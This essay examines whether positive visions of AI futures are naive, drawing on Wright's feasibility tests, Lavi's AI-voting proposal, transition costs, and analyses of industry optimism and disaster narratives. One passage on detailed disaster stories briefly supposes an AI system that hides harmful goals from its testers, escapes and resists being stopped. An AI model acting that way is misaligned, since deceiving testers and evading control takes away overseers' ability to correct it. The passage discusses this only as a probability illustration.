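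Results from the United States may also not apply in China. One theory predicts that fear has a greater effect in more collectivist cultures. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find this difference, which is mildly reassuring. But unlike a message that recommends vaccination, one that asks people to press their government for a treaty depends on their being able to do so safely.

### Writing a vision that people can act on

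There is some evidence for describing the good future first and the present obstacles second. Many policy reports open with a long account of what is wrong and end with an inspiring page about the future. Reversing that order takes no extra work, so even weak evidence is enough to justify trying it.

A vision should also describe how people treat each other and what ordinary citizens did to bring that about. If it says only that "by 2040, AI has cured most cancers," readers can only hope that it comes true. A more useful version might describe a nurse in 2040 who has time to sit with frightened patients because AI does her paperwork and because, in 2029, nurses and patients' groups insisted that hospitals spend part of the savings on care instead of cutting staff. Readers learn that the outcome depended partly on people like them.

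The same vision can include the danger. Fear appeals seem to do some good and little harm, and the hospital that cut its nurses would make an effective warning, but the writer should follow it with a remedy. The request to readers should be specific and modest enough to be credible. For example, they could ask their representative to fund public testing of powerful models, so that officials know what the systems can do before hospitals depend on them. Asking for one letter is also more promising than asking for years of activism, if people respond to political requests as they do to medical ones.

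## Do positive futures deserve to be called naive?

A critic could read about the nurse in 2040 who has time to sit with frightened patients and call the story naive. She might mean that hospitals could never work that way, or that the author has skipped the hard years before 2040. She might suspect that a company selling hospital software paid for the story, find it embarrassing, or think it insults nurses who are losing their jobs now. Each complaint needs its own answer, because one may apply to a story even if the others don't.

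### Could it work, and could anyone bring it about?

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright had good reason to take the charge of naivety seriously, as a socialist writing after the failure of central planning. In *Compass Points*, Wright (2006) proposed three tests for any alternative to existing institutions. An alternative is desirable if it embodies values worth pursuing, viable if, once in place, it would keep producing its intended benefits, and achievable if people could get there from where they are. Many desirable alternatives are not viable, and some viable ones are not achievable.

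Central planning failed the test of viability because its unintended consequences defeated its purpose. Viability can depend on circumstances. Wright thought a generous basic income might work in a country with a strong work ethic and a sense of collective obligation, but not in a highly individualistic consumer society.

A short AI vision shows how the tests work. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes that every citizen have an AI agent that knows her political views and votes for her on every bill. She could decide how much freedom to give it and step in whenever she liked. Direct democracy is impractical in a large country because nobody has time to read every bill, but an agent could read them all.

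Many people would find it desirable to have AI agents vote on their recorded preferences. A tenant could then influence the details of housing law instead of choosing every few years between two parties that ignore it. Others think citizens should persuade one another, and such agents would leave little room for that. Still, most visions do well on desirability, because authors choose futures they find attractive.

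Viability is harder to establish. Lavi assumes that developers have already solved the problems of error and bias, and asks what could still go wrong. She worries that people could manipulate the agents through the digital media they learn from, and that citizens who bear no responsibility for the results may vote on a whim. She suggests separate procedures for the most important laws, similar to those for constitutions today.

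A serious difficulty with her assumption about errors is that many agents could make the same mistake. Suppose 10 million agents vote and one company supplies 6 million of them. A flaw in its model makes 2 percent of those agents vote yes when their owners would have wanted them to vote no. This switches 120,000 votes and changes the margin by 240,000, enough to decide a close vote. Human voters probably make more mistakes than this, but their mistakes partly cancel out.

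Even perfect agents could produce bad results. If 60 percent of citizens want to spend more on hospitals and 60 percent want lower taxes, agents that vote faithfully on each bill will pass both, and somebody would still have to decide what to cut.

Lavi's vision does worst on achievability, as she admits. Leaders would have to gain enough power to set up the system and then give that power away, which people who seek power seldom want to do. Popper feared that a blueprint needs a strong ruler to carry it out, and this one also needs that ruler to step down. Her only reply is a version of Pascal's wager, that the system has at least a slight chance of being used if somebody develops it and none otherwise.

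The wager is sure to be worth making only if a failed attempt does no harm. A government that held a detailed model of each citizen's politics could use it to find dissidents. If such abuse is ten times as likely as success, the wager is worth making only if success would be more than ten times as good as the abuse would be bad.

Wright has a better answer to people who dismiss a future as unachievable. He accepts that wishful thinking can distort judgements about what is achievable, but he points out that nobody knows what the limits will be in a few decades. Those limits also depend partly on what people believe. Unlike exceeding the speed of light, a political change may become possible once enough people are convinced that the alternative would work. This is a reason to design institutions carefully, not to assume that enthusiasm will remove the obstacles. Wright warns that many heroic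 victories over oppression led to new forms of domination.

A town could test a smaller version of Lavi's idea by letting residents' agents advise on one part of the budget while the council kept the final decision. No ruler would have to give up power, and a failure would do little harm. People might still disagree about whether the trial had worked. Santos (2020), in *The Alternative to Utopia Is Myopia*, asks what knowledge reformers rely on when they identify a utopia worth building. An engineer might check whether the agents voted accurately, while a resident who distrusts the council might ask who can read her agent's records.

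Lavi's vision, as it stands, is naive about power. That criticism is much weaker against the town's trial, so critics should say which version they mean.

### The missing years

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most of the proposals it covers don't explain how to survive the transition to the society they describe, even if that society would work well. They skip a dangerous period in which AI is learning to do AI research, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished, and nobody has yet settled who will hold power. Choices made in those years will determine which future arrives, so the proposals leave out the part that people could most readily act on.

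Some writers on subjects other than AI also leave out the transition. The website degrowth.info, for people who want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth, quotes Kai Heron and Jodi Dean's description of transition as "a black box" between the present and idealised futures such as communism or a radical Green New Deal.

Describing the transition can change one's view of the whole project. In *Ruptural Transformation* (2009), a draft chapter, Wright borrows the idea of a "transition trough" from the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Even if socialism would eventually make the typical person better off, a sudden break with capitalism would first make her poorer by disrupting supply chains, credit and prices. If the trough is deep and long, supporting the change may not be in her interest. The middle class would probably suffer longest and abandon the coalition. The government would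 then lose an election or hold on to power undemocratically, which would defeat its purpose. Wright reaches this conclusion even though he assumes no violent resistance.

The same could happen with AI. Imagine a household that earns $60,000 a year and would go on earning it if the government did nothing. Under a plan to automate most office work and share the profits, it gets $45,000 a year for four years and $80,000 a year after that. The household breaks even at the end of the seventh year. If an election falls at the end of the fourth year, the household will be $60,000 worse off when it votes. The government could borrow $15,000 a year per household to cover the loss and recover the money later, but only if lenders believed the gains would come.

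Voters would also struggle to tell whether the plan was working. Wright notes that while conditions are getting worse, a path that ends well looks much like one that ends in ruin. Supporters who tell people to wait may be right, but supporters of a failed plan would say the same thing.

Visions that leave out the transition can be defended on the grounds that people must describe the future they want before anyone can plan how to reach it, and the same author need not do both. The present may also be a poor standard of comparison. Wright says his analysis would need changing if living standards were going to fall anyway, for example because technology caused mass unemployment. If the household's income would drop to $40,000 without the plan, $45,000 is an improvement from the first year.

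Both points are fair, but most positive visions of AI are still open to this complaint. It is probably the most serious of the five for policymakers, who can influence 2045 mainly through decisions in the years these visions skip. Plan A shows that authors can fill in those years, and that doing so helps critics find the weak points.

### Who gains from the story?

Many of the best-known hopeful accounts of AI come from people who sell it or invest in it. Lavi quotes a passage about democracy from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and calls it true and inspiring. But she also considers it part of a campaign by big technology companies to weaken regulation and convince people that the companies work for the public. She offers no evidence about Amodei's own motives.

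Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for patterns in such writing. He identified 19 influential AI executives and investors, found 32 substantial texts they had published since 2017, and kept two texts each from the seven who had written most on the subject. These seven include Amodei, Sam Altman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and the investor Marc Andreessen. Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences for excessive faith in technology as the answer to social problems, which he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, and for how the writer dealt with concerns about AI.

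Ten of the 14 texts combined a nearly utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that supported the doctrine, often by proposing more technology. The exception was a manifesto in which Andreessen acknowledged no risks. Five of the seven authors leaned further towards the doctrine in the later of their two texts. Pichai, for example, went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favourable in 2025.

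Pérez-Urbina scores a text by counting labelled sentences per thousand words, giving each a weight of 1 or 2, and subtracting the total for sentences that oppose the doctrine from the total for those that support it. A 2,000-word essay with six sentences about a utopian future, four that admit a risk and four that propose a technical remedy gets 10 for its supporting sentences and 2 for its opposing ones, so its score is 8. If the author proposes four laws instead of the technical remedies, each side gets 6 and the score falls to 0, although the essay's picture of the future has not changed.

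The score therefore depends heavily on which kind of remedy a writer prefers. That preference is informative if the problem is inequality, which software is unlikely to solve, but less so if a model gives wrong answers about drug doses, since fixing the model is a sensible response. The habit of admitting a risk and then resolving it also appears in the texts that Pérez-Urbina considers most critical of the doctrine, so it cannot by itself distinguish a promoter from someone who is sincerely worried. He presents the scores as a rough guide to where to read closely, and does not claim that the texts changed public opinion or policy.

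He is kinder to *Machines of Loving Grace* than Lavi is. He classes it as "Benign Techno-Optimism", which combines high hopes with serious attention to risks and non-technological remedies. But he adds that such writing could also protect the industry from more radical criticism. No essay could dispel that suspicion, because sounding more responsible would make it better at protecting the industry.

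People who tell frightening stories can gain from them too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with texts from two organisations that reject it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on harm to marginalised people. The paper examines each text's account of the future, the social order, the role of science, and how much people can still change.

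They found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR each describe a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt a particular remedy. MIRI wants governments to build a global "off switch", Andreessen wants entrepreneurs to be free of regulation, and DAIR wants communities to control research. Each remedy would give more influence to people its supporters already trust.

Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three stories deterministic, which seems too strong. A sailor who shouts that the ship will hit the rocks unless it turns believes that the crew can steer. Their claim that such stories make other options harder to see is more convincing, since the sailor mentions only turning when the crew might also slow down. With one text for each camp, the study can't show how common the pattern is, and they acknowledge not knowing how these ideas reach policymakers.

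A story can be true even when the person telling it stands to benefit. A drug company profits if its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work, but doctors still want a trial the company did not control. Readers of company visions should be just as careful, particularly about subjects the company would prefer to avoid, such as who will own the systems. The remaining problem is that companies can afford to repeat their visions endlessly, and few other people can. Lavi concludes that people outside the companies have a duty to develop their own visions, which is a better response than giving up on hopeful visions because companies use them.

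### Why good futures sound foolish

Some people dismiss a positive future without any argument, because it makes them cringe. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky tries to explain this reaction. He collected descriptions of utopias, added some of his own and asked several hundred people to rate them. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. In the most popular one, people could do whatever they liked as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. This surprised him because most of the respondents were on the political left. A utopia built around government was rated very poorly, but he wrote that description himself, and a better writer might have earned it a higher rating.

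Karnofsky thinks that utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they have so little conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction, humour and even friendships from facing difficulties together. They sound homogeneous because a detailed picture has to show one way of life, which will suit only a few readers. When everyone in the picture lives that way, the result seems totalitarian, a point Karnofsky repeats in *Visualizing Utopia*. They sound alien because people value many things about their lives that they could not list, so they notice that something is missing without knowing what.

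Karnofsky takes B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* as an example. Its characters work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. He admits that each sentence in a summary of the novel sounds like an improvement on life today, but he still pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

An author who tries to avoid this by writing only about freedom and choice has the opposite problem, because nobody can picture the result. One solution is to change fewer things at a time. *icely's Shortform* describes Karnofsky's framework as running from the present with a few specific changes to a radical utopia. A writer on AI could begin with a town much like today's in which doctors can cure dementia and most people work three days a week. The rest of daily life could stay familiar to readers, including their street, their football team and their quarrels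 with the neighbours.

A good future may be hard to describe well. Karnofsky suspects that today's world would sound horrible to most people who lived a thousand years ago. A medieval farmer might hear that his descendants would leave the village, live among strangers and pay other strangers to care for their parents. He would be right about what they had lost but might not take in that nearly all their children would survive.

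Seeming foolish can still harm a professional. Karnofsky attended the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, the only one he could find on the subject. Even there, people often used "utopian" as an insult, roughly meaning someone naive enough to think he knows how the world should be, and he sensed that they found his polling goofy. In *Real Utopias* (2011), Wright observes that people in practical politics call a proposal utopian to dismiss it as impractical and irrelevant, which he thinks is "too quick".

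The incentives probably favour pessimism. An official who warns of a disaster that never comes can say that the warning worked, but one who promises a cure for dementia by 2035 will have to explain herself if there is no cure by then. Nobody cited here has measured how hopeful writing affects careers, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it would help explain why cautious people leave the subject to novelists and salesmen.

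A reader's cringe is poor evidence about whether a future is possible, but understanding it can help the author revise the vision. For example, a reader who recoils from a world without work may be worried that nobody would need her.

### Cheerfulness and present harm

Someone who has just lost her job to a chatbot may not want to hear a hopeful vision of 2045. At a workshop in Cambridge hosted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a participant told a speaker that his enthusiasm for positive visions was part of a trend of "toxic positivity", the pressure to stay upbeat however bad things are. The speaker, a futurist whose talk The Good Men Project republished, replied that good work on the future has to be brutally honest about present conditions. He thought that people who cannot imagine anything better are unable to act.

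His talk included a story that answers the objection more fully. Robert Jungk, who wanted to take planning for the future out of the hands of elites, once worked with young Germans chosen through a television station's competition. He had heard that they were deeply pessimistic, but in his workshops they produced hopeful pictures. One of them explained that the competition had asked what future they expected, while Jungk had asked what future they wanted. Toxic positivity pushes people to expect good things, whereas a desirable-future exercise can leave them as gloomy as before about what will happen.

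The political form of the complaint is harder to answer. Promised benefits can become a reason to tolerate harm today, and the people who suffer the harm may not be the ones who benefit. A company criticized for the low pay of the workers who label its data could respond by talking about the diseases its models will cure. Even if the cures are real, they will not raise those workers' pay.

In experiments by Fernando and colleagues, imagining a good society left people less satisfied with the society they had, which is some evidence that it does not make them complacent. People who focus on present harm also have positive visions. DAIR, for example, wants research participants to be paid and treats refusing to build a harmful system as a legitimate choice, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev. Such a vision makes present harm easier to see by giving people something to compare the present with.

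Only the complaint's point about fairness is still valid. An author who asks some people to make sacrifices now for a better future should say who those people are, what they will get, and whether anyone has asked them.

### Why a detailed disaster sounds more realistic

Readers often treat a careful story about AI destroying civilisation as sober analysis, while an equally careful story about things going well sounds to them like science fiction. They have both good and bad reasons for this.

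The best reason to call positive futures naive is that they may require more things to go right. Suppose a good future requires all six of a set of conditions, such as avoiding a war over AI and preventing a dictator from controlling it, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being met. The chance of meeting all six is only 53 percent, so failure is nearly as likely as success even though each condition will probably be met.

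The calculation changes if people can repair mistakes. If society gets a second chance at each condition that fails and succeeds 80 percent of the time, each condition has a 98 percent chance of holding, and all six together have an 89 percent chance. The conditions may also depend on one another, because a government competent enough to avoid a war may also be competent enough to share the gains. Greater doubt about success stories is therefore justified when failures are permanent, as with extinction or a dictatorship nobody can remove. It is much less justified for AI in hospitals or schools, where people can usually correct a bad decision.

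This reasoning supports only a general claim that something may go wrong. A detailed disaster story describes one particular way of going wrong, which also requires many things to happen. An AI system might have to acquire harmful goals, hide them from its testers, escape, gather resources and defeat every attempt to stop it. If each step has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 3 percent. Every added detail makes a story less likely, whether it ends well or badly, although details tend to make it feel more likely. The objection that a success story has too many steps therefore applies to detailed disaster stories too.

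Because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, readers of a disaster story ask only whether it could happen. With a success story, they also ask whether they would want to live in that future, and for the reasons Karnofsky gives, they often would not. They may then call the story unrealistic when they mean that they dislike it.

How likely an imagined future needs to be depends on what the author wants readers to do. A disaster with a 3 percent chance is a good reason for a cheap precaution, such as giving hospitals a way to work when their computers fail. A plan that stakes a country's economy on success needs a much higher chance of succeeding. A disaster also needs to be more likely if the author treats it as a forecast, or uses it to argue for something as drastic as a permanent halt to AI development.

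### Telling a serious vision from a naive one

A reader can learn a lot by looking for a few things that naive authors leave out. An author might promise every child an AI tutor by 2035.

| What to look for | A naive version | A more serious version |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Every child has a patient, brilliant tutor | Public schools run the tutors, taxes pay for them, and teachers decide when pupils use them |
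| The hardest years | Results improve at once | Results may fall for two years while teachers learn the system, so schools get extra staff |
| Losers | Everyone benefits | Private tutors lose income, and the plan includes help for them |
| Remedies | Better software will correct any mistakes | Inspectors can suspend a tutor, and parents can appeal to a person |
| Failure | The author does not consider it | If pupils in trial schools read no better by 2030, the government stops expanding the programme |
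| Disagreement | All children learn this way | Families can refuse without losing their school place |

The rows about the hardest years and failure probably matter most, because an author has to think about how things could go wrong to fill them in. Length is a weaker sign of careful thought, since Lavi's short paper is more honest about its main weakness than many longer visions. Precision is also a weaker sign, since anyone can attach an exact date to a guess.

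Readers can also test a positive vision by imagining someone else in the author's place. If a company wants an AI tutor for every child, they can ask whether the plan would still look attractive if a competitor or the government supplied the tutors. A plan that is attractive only when the author's company is the supplier is closer to an advertisement.

A clever promoter could still fill in every row of the table. Pérez-Urbina therefore recommends comparing what AI leaders say with what their companies do, including how they lobby, design their products and treat their workers. If a company promises that its tutors will support teachers but lobbies for a law that lets schools replace teachers, the lobbying is better evidence of the future the company is working towards.
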